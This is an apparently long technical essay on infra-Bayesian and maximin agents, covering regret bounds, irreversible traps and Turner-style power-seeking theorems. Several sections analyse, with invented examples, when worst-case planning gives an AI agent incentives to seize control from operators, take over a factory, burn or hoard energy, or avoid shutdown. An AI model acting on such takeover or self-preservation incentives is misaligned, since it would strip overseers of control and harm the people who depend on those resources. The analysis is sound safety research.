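D_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, roughly the number of unknown parameters. D_W is the number of independent linear conditions that a hypothesis places on the average outcome, and C is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. R roughly measures how unevenly the unknown parameters show up in the outcomes. S, which lies between 0 and 1, is the sine of the angle at which a hypothesis's conditions meet the boundary of the set of possible outcomes. If that angle is shallow, a small error in estimating the conditions can greatly change Murphy's worst option.

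The √N matters most because it limits how fast regret can grow. If the agent plays a hundred times as many rounds, the bound on its total regret grows about tenfold, so the bound on its average shortfall per round falls to about a tenth. Kosoy also proves that regret grows only with the logarithm of N if hypotheses differ by at least some minimum amount whenever confusing them would lead the agent to choose a worse arm.

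These bounds require each hypothesis to consist of equations, such as a fixed average for the total number of leisure trips. Inequalities can be much harder to learn. Kosoy shows that, for hypotheses that place the average outcome on one side of a boundary in D dimensions, regret can grow roughly as N^((D−3)/(D−1)). That is N^0.5 for D = 5 but N^0.9 for D = 21, which is hardly better than not learning at all. This limitation matters because a hypothesis that would make a maximin agent less cautious may well be an inequality, such as a cap on the probability that someone switches it off.

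Appel and Kosoy's 2025 theory covers a much wider range of problems. Their general bound is

> regret ≤ 2T × dec + α + 2Tδ.

The *decision-estimation coefficient*, dec, measures how much reward per round the agent may have to give up while its observations cannot distinguish between the hypotheses that matter. For the agent to learn, dec must shrink as the agent's estimates become more accurate. α bounds the agent's total overestimate of its rewards, and δ is the probability that the bounds on its errors fail.

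An ordinary learner doesn't need a separate limit on overestimates, because accurate predictions rule them out. With credal sets, a prediction can be consistent with the true hypothesis and still be too high. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm's average reward is at least 0.7. The agent could keep predicting 0.9 even though the arm actually gives 0.8. Appel and Kosoy solve this with an estimator modelled on a prediction market, in which each hypothesis has its own bettor. An additional "pessimistic bettor" makes money whenever the market overestimates the reward. The total wealth is fixed, so the pessimistic bettor cannot keep winning, which limits how much the market can overestimate.

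For the linear bandits Kosoy had studied, the new theory reduces the factor D_Z² in the main term to D_Z. It also covers robust Markov decision processes, which have changing states, as in Gelb's tiger example. The agent plays T episodes of H steps each, always starting from the same state. If rewards are suitably bounded, regret is at most about H√(S³AT), with S now being the number of states and A the number of actions. An earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). The credal sets can have any shape, so the result also covers inequalities, as long as the number of states is finite.

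Researchers who study adversarial reinforcement learning typically compare the agent with the best choice in hindsight, which is a more demanding benchmark than the maximin value. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of robust decision processes in which regret against the hindsight benchmark grows exponentially with the length of the episode. The maximin benchmark avoids this result because it is less demanding.

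Regret measures the agent's earnings, and these can be good even if the agent greatly overestimates Murphy's options. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) studies how accurately a learner can identify those options, in a setting without actions or rewards. In one example, a learner predicts the motion of a car without assuming anything about the driver. Physics limits where the car can be next, so the learner names a set of possible positions. It makes an "overconfidence mistake" if the car ends up outside the set, and an "underconfidence mistake" if the set includes a position that the true hypothesis rules out. For any class of hypotheses, the smallest achievable number of mistakes either stays bounded, grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, or grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If there are finitely many hypotheses, a learner can keep its mistakes below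 the number of hypotheses however long it runs, so it attributes impossible options to Murphy only a limited number of times.

None of these regret bounds guarantees that the agent can do the necessary computation in a reasonable time. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) present an efficient learner, with regret that grows roughly as √T, for the case where the arms and outcomes each fill a ball, the rewards are linear and the hypotheses consist of equations. They also show that several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so no efficient method exists for them unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

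A simpler version of the learner, with regret of about T^(2/3), becomes more pessimistic with experience. It starts with a narrow estimate of what Murphy can do and widens the estimate whenever the average outcome falls outside it. The learner might never discover options that Murphy doesn't use, but these don't increase its regret because they don't reduce its reward. This is a sensible way to learn if the agent can tolerate Murphy using each option once.

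### The first experiments

Aryal and colleagues' agent stores an infradistribution as a finite list of its corner points. Updating on evidence changes these points but never adds new ones, so the list stays manageable. Before each action, the agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value from a fixed set and draws an action from it.

One experiment repeated the choice between the two bets described earlier. An unknown mechanism could choose new success probabilities within the allowed ranges each round, so the problem resembles the second coin. The infra-Bayesian agent sticks to the second bet even if the first keeps succeeding more often. If the probabilities were in fact always 0.7 and 0.4, the agent would average 0.3 less per round than it would with the first bet, but its regret against the maximin value of 0.4 would be zero. Aryal and colleagues defend this behaviour by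 arguing that an adversary could be making the first bet look attractive. That is a good defence if the agent has no reason to expect the probabilities to stay the same. If it does, its hypotheses should include some with fixed probabilities, so that it can learn them.

In the slot-machine experiment, the better arm might carry a risk of losing 1,000. The agent could learn which arm was better, because the experiment gave that question ordinary probabilities. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's catastrophe rate was 0.040. A greedy Bayesian, which always pulls the arm that currently looks best, had the same rate if its prior was correct, but a rate of 0.650 if it started out believing that only 1% of worlds were risky. Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its current beliefs, lowered the misinformed Bayesian's rate only to 0.645.

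The infra-Bayesian agent had high regret when 99% of worlds were safe because its caution did not fade. Only the better arm could be dangerous, so the agent learned which arm was worse and kept pulling it. The worse arm behaves the same in safe and risky worlds, so pulling it could never show the agent that its world was safe.

That regret was high only against the benchmark that Aryal and colleagues chose, which assumes knowledge of the true world. By the maximin standard, the agent's regret was almost zero. Its union of safe and risky worlds guaranteed only the worse arm's average reward of 0.3, which the agent earned. If it had treated safe and risky worlds as separate hypotheses in a prior mixture, the benchmark in a safe world would have been 0.7, and the agent would eventually have had to try the better arm to keep its regret low. In a risky world, it might have lost 1,000 by trying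 that arm.

These tasks have no changing state, so no action can limit what Murphy may do later. The experiments therefore don't test whether the agent has an incentive to seek control. The bandit problems behind the 2024 bounds have the same limitation.

In Appel and Kosoy's result for episodes, an early action can limit Murphy's later choices. If an agent can raise the maximin value of an episode by taking control of something at the start, a learner with low regret will tend to learn to do so. Learning can therefore reduce an incentive to take control that comes from not knowing which hypothesis is true, as with the conservation group. But it won't remove an incentive that comes from the true hypothesis, and it may give the agent one it did not have at first.

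### Traps

The conservation group also can't learn how likely extinction is by trial and error, because its only tiger population can die out just once. Extinction is a *trap*, an irreversible transition to a worse situation. The slot machine's dangerous arm is not a trap in this sense, despite the experiment's name, because an agent that loses 1,000 can keep playing and do better.

Traps can make it impossible to guarantee that regret grows more slowly than T, the number of rounds. Suppose an agent is in a hallway with two doors that lock permanently behind it. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 per round forever, and the other to a room that gives nothing. The hallway gives 0.5 per round, and nothing in it indicates which room is which. There is one hypothesis for each arrangement, and the benchmark under both is 1 per round. If the agent stays in the hallway, its regret is T/2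 under both hypotheses. If it goes through a door immediately, its regret is zero under one hypothesis and T under the other. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the two regrets always add up to at least T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. Regret therefore grows in proportion to T, and the problem isn't learnable.

Each hypothesis in the example contains only one environment, so Murphy plays no part in it. An ordinary Bayesian would be in the same position. Learning theorists therefore usually exclude traps by assumption. In a bandit problem, no action affects which arms are available later. In an episodic problem, a mistake can hurt the agent only until the episode ends. Other results assume that the agent can always return to where it was.

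These assumptions are particularly hard to accept for the actions that matter most here. An agent that is switched off permanently can't learn from the experience. Trying to seize control from its operators may be just as final, whether the attempt succeeds or leads them to shut the agent down for good. In such a world, the simple learner that ignores Murphy's options until he uses them might not survive his first use of one. Designers could let an agent practise in a simulation that restarts after every attempt, but its regret bound would then apply only to the simulation. A pessimistic agent designed by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter can instead hand difficult decisions to a human mentor.

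Without such help, the agent has to decide using the hypotheses and weights it started with. An agent that merges the two hypotheses in a Knightian union stays in the hallway, because the hallway guarantees 0.5 and neither door guarantees anything. An agent whose prior mixture assigns 60% to the hypothesis that the left-hand room yields 1 values the left-hand door at 0.6, so it goes through, with a 40% chance by its own estimate of getting nothing for the rest of its existence.

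## Does planning for the worst case reward taking control or destroying resources?

When an agent has to act before it can learn, as in the hallway, its choice depends on what its hypotheses allow Murphy to do. Taking control can raise the agent's guarantee by removing Murphy's worst options, as in the conservation group's case. But a takeover also has a worst permitted result, which the agent must compare with the worst result of holding back.

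### Taking over the factory

In an invented example, an agent needs a part from a supplier, and getting it adds 1 to the agent's utility. If the agent leaves the supplier alone, the part arrives with a probability between 0.2 and 0.9. If the agent takes over the supplier's factory, the part arrives with probability 0.6, but the takeover lowers the agent's utility by 0.2. The maximin agent takes over the factory because its expected utility is then 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, while leaving the supplier alone guarantees only 0.2. A Bayesian who uses the midpoint of the range leaves the supplier alone because that gives an expected utility of 0.55.

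Now suppose the supplier has a long record, so the agent knows that the part will arrive with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5. The agent has never run a factory, so if it takes over, the probability could be anything from 0.3 to 1. Taking over also reduces its utility by 0.1. The maximin agent now leaves the supplier alone, because that guarantees 0.4, while taking over guarantees only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The Bayesian agent takes over, because it expects 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 from doing so and only 0.45 from the supplier.

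In both versions, one can work out the highest cost that each agent would accept. If the probability of success is between *a* and *b* without a takeover and between *c* and *d* with one, the maximin agent will pay up to *c* − *a*. The Bayesian will pay up to the difference between the midpoints. Subtracting one from the other gives

> extra cost the maximin agent accepts = (*b* − *a*)/2 − (*d* − *c*)/2,

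or half the width of the range if the agent holds back, minus half the width if it takes over. With the unreliable supplier, this is 0.35 − 0 = 0.35, since the maximin agent would pay up to 0.4 and the Bayesian up to 0.05. With the familiar supplier, it is 0.05 − 0.35 = −0.3. The Bayesian would pay up to 0.2, while someone would have to pay the maximin agent 0.1 to take the factory. The conservation group's extra 0.06 comes from the same formula, because its programme replaced a range of width 0.12 with a single number.

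Planning for the worst case strengthens an agent's incentive to take control if the agent is more uncertain about what happens when it holds back than about what happens when it takes over. In the opposite case, it weakens the incentive. An AI system deciding whether to seize something that people run could be in either position. The people may have a long record to predict from, while nobody has tried the seizure, which might end in failure and permanent shutdown. But a system that can predict its own machinery well may be more uncertain about what people will do.

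The maximin agent considers only the bottom of each range. If taking control removes some of Murphy's options and adds none, it can't lower the guarantee (not counting any loss from the takeover itself), because the minimum over part of a set is never below the minimum over the whole. But it raises the guarantee only if it removes all the worst options. A takeover that reduced the supplier's range from [0.2, 0.9] to [0.2, 0.5] would leave the guarantee unchanged. One that fixed the probability at 0.25 would raise it by 0.05, even though it ruled out every higher probability. So a maximin agent may ruin something that was probably going well in order to raise its guarantee slightly.

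The incentive to take over is weaker when the agent's prior mixes hypotheses. Suppose the agent gives weight *w* to the hypothesis that the unreliable supplier's probability is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9, and the remaining weight to the hypothesis that it is exactly 0.55. Leaving the supplier alone is then worth 0.2*w* + 0.55(1 − *w*), which is less than 0.4, the value of taking over, only if *w* is above 3/7, or about 43%.

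### Burning energy so that Murphy cannot use it

If Murphy needs some resource to do harm, an agent might also raise its guarantee by destroying that resource. The reader who came up with the hopeless chess game arrived at this worry by asking what kind of rule would let an agent's actions restrict Murphy. The rule could limit time, such as by allowing only one flip per step in a string of bits, or it could make each action use something up. Suppose that flipping any bit also requires turning one of the first four bits from 1 to 0. Each flip by the agent then leaves Murphy one fewer flip, so the agent might want to flip bits just to restrict Murphy.

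In the physical world, the resource would be energy. The reader imagined a hidden superintelligence that turns all the usable energy nearby into a hellscape if the agent does X. One can imagine such a threat for every X, so the threats don't make any action look worse than the others. But they all require energy, so the agent could make them all less terrible by burning as much of it as possible. The reader concluded that the agent would set off "entropy-bombs".

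Appel objected that Murphy isn't a foe from whom one can withhold anything, and urged the reader to write down the equations instead. He then did so for two hypotheses. Under the normal hypothesis, the world behaves much as one would expect. Under the malice hypothesis, the harm Murphy can do grows with the energy available. Acting normally is worth 1 under the normal hypothesis and 0 under the malice hypothesis. Burning energy is worth *x*ₙ under the normal hypothesis and *x*ₘ under the malice hypothesis. If the agent's prior mixture gives the hypotheses weights *w*ₙ and *w*ₘ, acting normally is worth *w*ₙ and burning is worth *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *w*ₘ*x*ₘ. The agent acts normally if

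> *w*ₙ(1 − *x*ₙ) ≥ *w*ₘ*x*ₘ.

The left side is the probability that the world is normal, multiplied by what burning would lose there. The right side is the probability that the world is malicious, multiplied by what burning would gain there. For example, if burning is worth 0.6 in the normal world and 0.4 in the malicious one, the loss and the gain are both 0.4. The agent then acts normally if it gives the normal world a probability of at least 0.5.

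If burning energy loses little utility in the normal world, a much smaller weight on the malice hypothesis is enough to make the agent do it. For example, if burning were worth 0.99 in the normal world, the agent would burn energy whenever that weight was above 1/41, or about 2.4%. The inequality therefore gives more protection against precautions that lose a lot of utility than against those that lose little. This is somewhat worrying because a very capable agent might lose little by taking resources that other people need, if its utility function doesn't count their loss.

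A Knightian union assigns no weights to the hypotheses. Acting normally guarantees 0 and burning guarantees 0.4, so the agent always burns. It would do so even if burning were worth only 0.01 under each hypothesis.

A Bayesian can worry about malice too, so some of this behaviour doesn't come from planning for Murphy. Suppose a Bayesian gives the two hypotheses the same weights as the maximin agent does, but thinks that unburnt energy leads to disaster with probability *q* under the malice hypothesis. Acting normally is then worth 1 − *q* under that hypothesis instead of 0. If burning is still worth 0.4 there and *q* is below 0.6, acting normally is better under both hypotheses, so the Bayesian never burns energy, whatever the weights. The maximin agent burns it if malice has a weight above 0.5, because it treats disaster as certain under the malice hypothesis.

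Appel thought a real agent would probably do something less drastic than either option, acting normally at first and burning energy only if things started to go wrong. This helps only if the hypothesis guarantees a warning. Suppose it does, and waiting is worth 1 in the normal world and 0.2 in the malicious one. Waiting then beats burning at once if the normal hypothesis has a weight above 1/3. But if Murphy may strike without warning, waiting is worth 0 in the malicious world, and the threshold goes back to 0.5.

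Suppose an agent waits through the first day and Murphy doesn't strike, though he could have left it with nothing. Under the malice hypothesis, the agent's guarantee as judged from the prior is already zero, whatever it does on later days. The update rule therefore gives the hypothesis no weight, and the agent has no further reason to burn energy because of it. An uneventful first day doesn't remove the hypothesis if, under it, Murphy cannot strike until some later date.

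### Burning, taking and guarding

Destroying a resource is only one way to keep it from causing harm. The agent could also take it and guard it, which would leave the agent with more power instead of leaving everyone with less. Suppose guarding the energy is worth 0.8 in the normal world. Its value in the malicious world depends on whether Murphy can interfere with the store, as in this extension of the example:

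| Plan | Malicious world | Normal world |
|---|---|---|
| Act normally | 0 | 1 |
| Burn the energy | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Take and guard it, if the store is safe | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Take and guard it, if Murphy can reach the store | 0.1 | 0.8 |

If the store is safe, guarding is better than burning in both worlds. The agent then takes the energy if malice has a weight above 2/9 (about 22%), so it departs from normal behaviour at a lower weight than it would if it could only burn. If Murphy can reach the store, guarding is never the best plan, because acting normally is better than guarding when the normal hypothesis has a weight above 1/3, and burning is better than guarding when that weight is below 0.6. Planning for the worst case therefore favours accumulation only if what the agent accumulates is safe under its hypotheses.

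Burning energy also helps only if Murphy could use it to produce something worse than having no energy. One commenter on the theory, who thinks of Murphy as a kind of entropy, pointed out that a minefield left over from a war is worse than a wasteland, and that wrecking things at random in a world arranged to be as bad as possible would probably improve it. But an agent whose utility depends only on how many factories are working, with a minimum of zero, gains nothing by burning all the energy. Murphy can do no worse than leave it with no working factories, and burning everything has the same result. The agent might still destroy part of a resource if the rest was enough to run its factories but too little for Murphy to wreck them. An agent that assigns negative value to some outcomes, such as suffering, has a stronger reason to burn energy.

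Another reader thought that the agent would be destructive even without a hypothesis about malice. Suppose the agent understands all of physics except one fundamental particle, and someone processes data about that particle on an insecure computer. The reader predicted that the agent would treat the computer as if it were running a hostile superintelligence, and might blow up the laboratory. More generally, the reader suggested that problems arise when the set of possibilities is narrow enough for the agent to win but wide enough that it must spend resources fighting an imaginary opponent.

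Kosoy replied, much as with the stroke, that the agent doesn't start with complete Knightian uncertainty about everything. That answers the example if some hypothesis with reasonable weight limits what the particle can do. The reader's general point still holds, because it describes the malice hypothesis fairly well. The incentive to take control or destroy resources comes from hypotheses that give Murphy a lot of choice but still let the agent limit the damage.

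### Is this Pascal's mugging?

The reader who worried about energy also wondered whether the problem was just a case of Pascal's mugging. In that puzzle, a stranger threatens to cause enormous harm by supernatural means unless you hand over your wallet. You don't believe the threat, but if you maximise expected value with no limit on how bad an outcome can be, the stranger can always name a harm large enough to outweigh your disbelief.

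The comparison is good under a prior mixture. The right side of Appel's inequality multiplies a probability by a gain, so if the gain has no limit, a tiny weight on malice can outweigh everything else. A Bayesian has the same problem for the same reason. If utility runs from 0 to 1, as in the examples above, a hypothesis with a weight of one in a billion can add at most one billionth to the value of any plan, which is too little to make the agent hand over its wallet.

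Bounding utility creates its own problems. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call a view "reckless" if it will give up a near-certain good for a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous one, and "timid" if at some point it refuses the gamble, however large the prize. They argue that timidity tends to require implausibly extreme risk aversion, and that even timid views recommend some long shots. Timidity can also make a decision depend on events in remote regions that the decision can't affect. An infra-Bayesian agent with bounded utility is timid, so it has these problems as well as protection from muggers.

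A Knightian union leaves an agent more exposed than the usual Pascal's mugging does, because the threat works without any probability attached. If the union contains one hypothesis in which the stranger is harmless and another in which refusing to pay means losing everything, the agent pays. If someone adds a third hypothesis in which paying means losing everything, neither option guarantees anything and the agent becomes indifferent. Opposing threats don't cancel as neatly when the agent is deciding whether to burn energy, because a threat to punish paying and a threat to punish refusing may both need energy to carry out. Burning energy would become pointless only if the union included a hypothesis in which something equally terrible happens because the energy is gone.

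### Is it ordinary risk aversion?

Appel also replied that using resources to guard against the worst case is "just ordinary risk aversion". That is right in the broad mathematical sense described above, where infradistributions correspond to a family of cautious ways of valuing gambles. But economists usually use "risk aversion" more narrowly, to mean disliking gambles even when the odds are known. They call a dislike of unknown odds "ambiguity aversion". A maximin agent is indifferent between a certain utility of 0.5 and a fair coin flip between utilities of 0 and 1. It becomes cautious only if the coin's bias is uncertain.

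These two attitudes can lead to different precautions. *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection* (Alary, Gollier and Treich, 2012) compares spending that reduces the size of a loss ("self-insurance"), such as sprinklers in case of fire, with spending that reduces its probability ("self-protection"), such as safer wiring. For an agent seeking security, self-insurance resembles keeping backups, and self-protection resembles controlling whatever might attack it.

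The agent in Alary and colleagues' model follows a less pessimistic rule than maximin. It assigns probabilities to the possible distributions but gives extra weight to the unfavourable ones, so it acts as if the loss were more likely than its average estimate. Maximin is the extreme case of this rule. Alary and colleagues assume that the uncertainty about probabilities concerns a single bad state, and that self-protection lowers the probability of that state by the same amount under every distribution. Under these and some further conditions, ambiguity aversion makes the agent spend more on self-insurance but less on self-protection.

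An example shows why. Suppose the agent has $100, its utility is the square root of its wealth, and it will lose $75 with a probability from 0.1 to 0.5. Write *p* for the probability it uses in its decision. For small purchases, what it will pay to reduce the chance of loss, per unit of probability, is

> [√100 − √25] / [*p* × 0.1 + (1 − *p*) × 0.05],

where 0.1 and 0.05 are the utility of an extra dollar when the agent has $25 and $100. At the midpoint, *p* = 0.3, the agent will pay about 77 cents to lower the probability by one percentage point. A maximin agent uses *p* = 0.5 and will pay only about 67 cents. Avoiding the loss is worth the same to both agents, but the payment hurts more if the loss happens anyway, and the maximin agent plans as if that were more likely. By contrast, an additional dollar in the event of a loss is worth about 46 cents to the agent at the midpoint and 67 cents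 to the maximin agent.

This is consistent with the example of the conservation group, which was willing to pay more for its anti-poaching programme because it planned for the worst. That programme lowered the probability of extinction and also replaced an uncertain probability with a known one, whereas Alary and colleagues' self-protection leaves the uncertainty as wide as before. If the programme had instead moved the group's range from [0.08, 0.2] to [0.02, 0.14], both the maximin group and the Bayesian one would have paid up to 0.06 for it, since the group's utility is linear. The maximin agent pays a premium for making a threat predictable, but not for making an unpredictable threat uniformly smaller, for which it may even pay less than a Bayesian one if its utility is curved.

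The result on self-protection is fairly fragile. In the published version, Alary, Gollier and Treich (2013) claim only that ambiguity aversion "may" reduce demand for self-protection. *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention* considers effort made before the uncertainty resolves, as it usually is in practice, and derives plausible conditions under which ambiguity aversion raises demand for both kinds of precaution. Economic theory therefore doesn't show that a pessimistic agent will prefer backups to control, only that "cautious" is too vague a description to predict which the agent will choose.

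Insurance also provides a case similar to that of the inexperienced factory owner. *Do You Trust Your Insurer?* examines customers who are unsure how likely the insurer is to pay a valid claim. Pessimists normally choose to buy protection, but the more averse to ambiguity these customers are, the less insurance they buy, because they can't rely on it to pay out.

### Acting early, waiting and leaving

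An agent that could take control now can often do so later instead. Economists treat the ability to delay an irreversible action as an option with a value of its own, because waiting lets the holder see how things turn out. Miao and Wang (2004), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, examine what happens to that value when the holder plans for the worst case. Each period, their agent can stop and take a payoff or continue, in which case Murphy picks the probabilities for the next period from a fixed set. This is essentially the game that Gelb's conservation group plays. (Miao and Wang distinguish their approach from that of Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who start from robust control theory, which designs controllers that work even if the model of the system is somewhat wrong.)

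In one of their examples, an investor can pay 145 for a project initially worth 100. In each of the next two periods, the project's value rises or falls by half. A payoff one period away counts for a fifth as much as one today. Suppose the value has risen once, to 150. Investing at that point yields 5. If the value rises again, to 225, investing will yield 80. If the investor thinks the probability of a second rise is 1/2, waiting is worth 0.2 × 1/2 × 80 = 8, so the investor waits. If the investor thinks the probability could be as low as 1/4 and plans for that case, waiting is worth only 4, so the investor invests immediately. Pessimism about what will happen during the wait makes the investor act sooner.

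The effect can reverse if the payoff from acting is also uncertain. Miao and Wang give formulas for an investor who sees a new value each period, drawn from a known distribution except that, with probability ε, Murphy may choose the distribution. Suppose the known distribution spreads values evenly from 0 to 1, and each period counts for 0.9 as much as the one before. In one version, the investor pays 0.5 to receive the current value once. In the other, the investor pays 5 to receive the current value and all later ones. With no ambiguity (ε = 0), the investor waits for a value of at least 0.76 in both versions.

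If ε is 0.1, the threshold falls slightly in the one-off version, to about 0.75, but rises to about 0.96 in the version with continuing income. In that version, Murphy affects the income from the project as well as the value of waiting, and the loss of income matters more. At ε = 0.5, the investor would never invest. For an agent considering a takeover, the one-off version is like a prize it can secure at once, and the version with continuing income is like a position it must go on holding in an uncertain world. Planning for the worst encourages the agent to hurry only in the first case. Political or economic control seems closer to the second, because it can fail long after the agent acquires it.

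Miao and Wang apply the same analysis to a firm that can close down. Ambiguity about future profits makes the firm close sooner if it knows what it will receive for closing. If that payoff is also ambiguous, or is the only thing that is, the firm may stay open longer. Closing is a way to escape Murphy by giving up control, as Ingrid did when she declined to bet. An agent that can withdraw safely may therefore have no use for power over the source of its uncertainty.

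Some evidence suggests that people respond differently to risk and ambiguity in real decisions. Izhakian and Yermack's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Exercise of Employee Stock Options* estimated both for the shares underlying executives' stock options. Executives held their options longer when the share price was more volatile, but tended to exercise them earlier when ambiguity was greater. This fits the case where acting ends the uncertainty, since an executive who exercises an option can sell the shares. However, it doesn't show that executives follow the maximin rule.

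### Saving for the worst case

None of these decisions involves building up resources in general, which is closer to what people usually mean by seeking power. A saving problem, again with invented numbers, shows when pessimism encourages it. Suppose an agent has 100 units to divide between today and tomorrow, and its utility is the sum of the square roots of what it consumes each day. Tomorrow it will receive an income between 0 and 100. An agent that expects exactly 50 saves 25, so it can consume 75 each day. A maximin agent plans for an income of 0, so it saves 50, twice as much.

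Now suppose the agent will receive no income tomorrow and isn't sure how much of its savings will survive. If it expects half to survive, it saves about 33. If the surviving fraction could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, the maximin agent plans for 0.2 and saves only about 17. As with the guarded energy, storing resources is less attractive when Murphy can deplete them.

This also depends on how badly the agent needs to have something left. If its utility is instead the sum of −1/*c* for each day's consumption *c*, running out is disastrous, so the agent saves more when it expects to lose more of its savings. It saves about 59 if it expects half to survive, and about 69 if it plans for only a fifth to survive. Planning for the worst case makes this agent accumulate more whether Murphy threatens its income or its store, while an agent with square-root utility accumulates more only if the threat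 is to its income.

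## Do the theorems about power-seeking cover maximin agents?

Whether it was better to take over the factory or burn the energy depended on one goal and one set of invented numbers. Some researchers have proved more generally that agents tend to seek power under most of the goals they might have. Their proofs assume that each plan leads to outcomes with known odds, so it isn't obvious that the results also hold for an agent that plans for Murphy.

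### Counting goals

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) simplifies the video game Pac-Man to three possible endings. The agent can go left, where a ghost kills it, or right, where it can choose between a cherry and an apple. Suppose its utility function gives these endings the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Of the six possible orders, two give the highest value to death and four give it to a fruit. An agent that maximises utility therefore goes right under twice as many orders as it goes left.

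An *orbit* is the set of all utility functions you can get by rearranging one utility function's values among the outcomes. When Turner and Tadepalli write that an agent "tends" to choose one option over another, they mean that in every orbit, at least as many utility functions favour the first option as favour the second. Counting utility functions this way doesn't measure how likely anyone is to build an agent that has one of them.

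The counting method comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which studies agents that follow the best possible policy in an environment with finitely many states. It defines a state's power as the average, over a range of reward functions, of how well such an agent can do from there, ignoring the reward for the state it is already in. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which it can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average value of the higher of two such rewards.

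One option contains a *copy* of another if swapping some pairs of states turns everything the agent could do after the smaller option into something it could do after the larger one. If the agent can reach the states involved only through these two options, most reward functions favour the larger option. Turner and colleagues also prove that an agent maximising its average reward over an unlimited future tends not to settle in any particular state if it could settle elsewhere. Models often represent shutdown as a state the agent can never leave, so in those models the agent tends to avoid it. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

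Turner and Tadepalli show that an agent's way of deciding only has to be *retargetable*, not optimal. This means that whenever the agent favours the smaller set of outcomes, some reassignment of the utilities makes it favour the larger set. If *n* reassignments do this and never produce the same utility function twice, the utility functions that make the agent favour the larger set outnumber the others by at least *n* to one. Agents that meet this condition include those that accept anything above a threshold, those that take the best of a few random options, and quantilizers, which pick at random from their best-ranked options.

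An agent isn't retargetable if it always goes left whatever its utility function, or if it lacks the skill to reach the larger set. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm that never gets out of the first room in the game Montezuma's Revenge. No choice of rewards can make it leave, so it can't be retargeted to outcomes outside the room. They expect better algorithms to be easier to retarget, and therefore more inclined to seek power.

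Neither paper discusses maximin, so we need to check whether a maximin agent is retargetable. One theorem in the 2022 paper applies to any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available lotteries, where a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. But it treats each plan as a single lottery, while a maximin agent's plan comes with a credal set of lotteries. How the lotteries are grouped into these sets affects what the agent can guarantee. Suppose four lotteries have expected utilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If one plan lets Murphy choose between 0.2 and 0.4 and another lets him choose between 0.6 and 0.8, the agent can guarantee 0.6. If the plans instead group 0.2 with 0.8 and 0.4 with 0.6, it can guarantee only 0.4.

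### From lotteries to credal sets

The counting argument still works for credal sets under one extra condition. Neither paper contains the extension below, though it uses the same steps.

Write L(*C*, *u*) for the lower expectation of the utility function *u* over the credal set *C*. Let φ be a rule that swaps some pairs of outcomes. Then φ*u* is the utility function after the outcomes in each pair have exchanged utilities, and φ*C* is the credal set after they have exchanged probabilities. Making both exchanges only relabels the outcomes, so

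> L(φ*C*, φ*u*) = L(*C*, *u*).

Swapping twice restores the original, so L(*C*, φ*u*) = L(φ*C*, *u*) also holds. Permuting the utility function therefore has the same effect as permuting the credal set.

Now suppose the agent must choose between options A and B, each of which leaves it with several plans. Write V_A(*u*) for the best guarantee that any plan under A provides, and V_B(*u*) for the best under B. Suppose also that for every plan under A with a credal set *C*, there is a plan under B with the credal set φ*C*. B can then match under φ*u* whatever A guarantees under *u*, and the reverse swap works too. If *u* favours A, so that V_A(*u*) is greater than V_B(*u*), this gives

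> V_B(φ*u*) ≥ V_A(*u*) > V_B(*u*) ≥ V_A(φ*u*).

So φ*u* favours B. The swap never turns two different utility functions into the same one, so each utility function that favours A has its own counterpart that favours B. In every orbit, then, at least as many utility functions favour B as favour A. If B contains *n* copies of A, and the swap that produces each copy leaves the others unchanged, at least *n* times as many favour B as favour A.

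A plan under B also works if it leaves Murphy only part of φ*C*, because removing some of his options never lowers the minimum. But a plan that leaves him more than φ*C* may not work. The theorem for ordinary agents has no such condition, because each of their credal sets contains only one lottery, which leaves Murphy no choice.

The result also covers an agent with a prior mixture, because the weighted averages of Murphy's choices form a credal set. It still holds for hypotheses in which Murphy responds to the agent's whole policy, as in Newcomb's problem, because the argument depends only on the credal set that each policy produces.

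### Who chooses from the larger set?

The extra condition can reverse the result. Suppose there are four outcomes, whose utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Option A leads to outcome 1 for certain, while option B leads to outcome 2, 3 or 4. How often the agent prefers B depends on how the world settles which of the three it gets:

| After option B | Value of B | How often the agent prefers B |
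|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses | Highest of the three utilities | 3/4 |
| An even lottery decides | Average of the three | 1/2 |
| Murphy chooses | Lowest of the three | 1/4 |

If the agent chooses, it prefers B unless outcome 1 is the best of the four, so it prefers B three quarters of the time. If Murphy chooses, the agent prefers B only when outcome 1 is the worst of the four, which happens a quarter of the time. With the lottery, the agent prefers B half the time, because replacing every utility *u* with 1 − *u* reverses its preference and the new utilities are just as likely.

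If the agent chooses, B contains three copies of A, because the agent can obtain any of three outcomes for certain. If Murphy chooses, B has only one plan, whose credal set includes every lottery over the three outcomes, and the condition holds in the other direction. Swapping outcome 1 with any of the others turns A's certain outcome into one that Murphy could have picked under B, so the count favors A by three to one.

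Turner and Tadepalli also prove that agents that try to *minimise* utility tend to end up in the larger set of outcomes, because the worst outcome, like the best, is more likely to be in it. Murphy is a minimiser of this kind, so a maximin agent has reason to avoid options that leave Murphy many outcomes to choose from, much as an ordinary agent has reason to seek options that leave it many.

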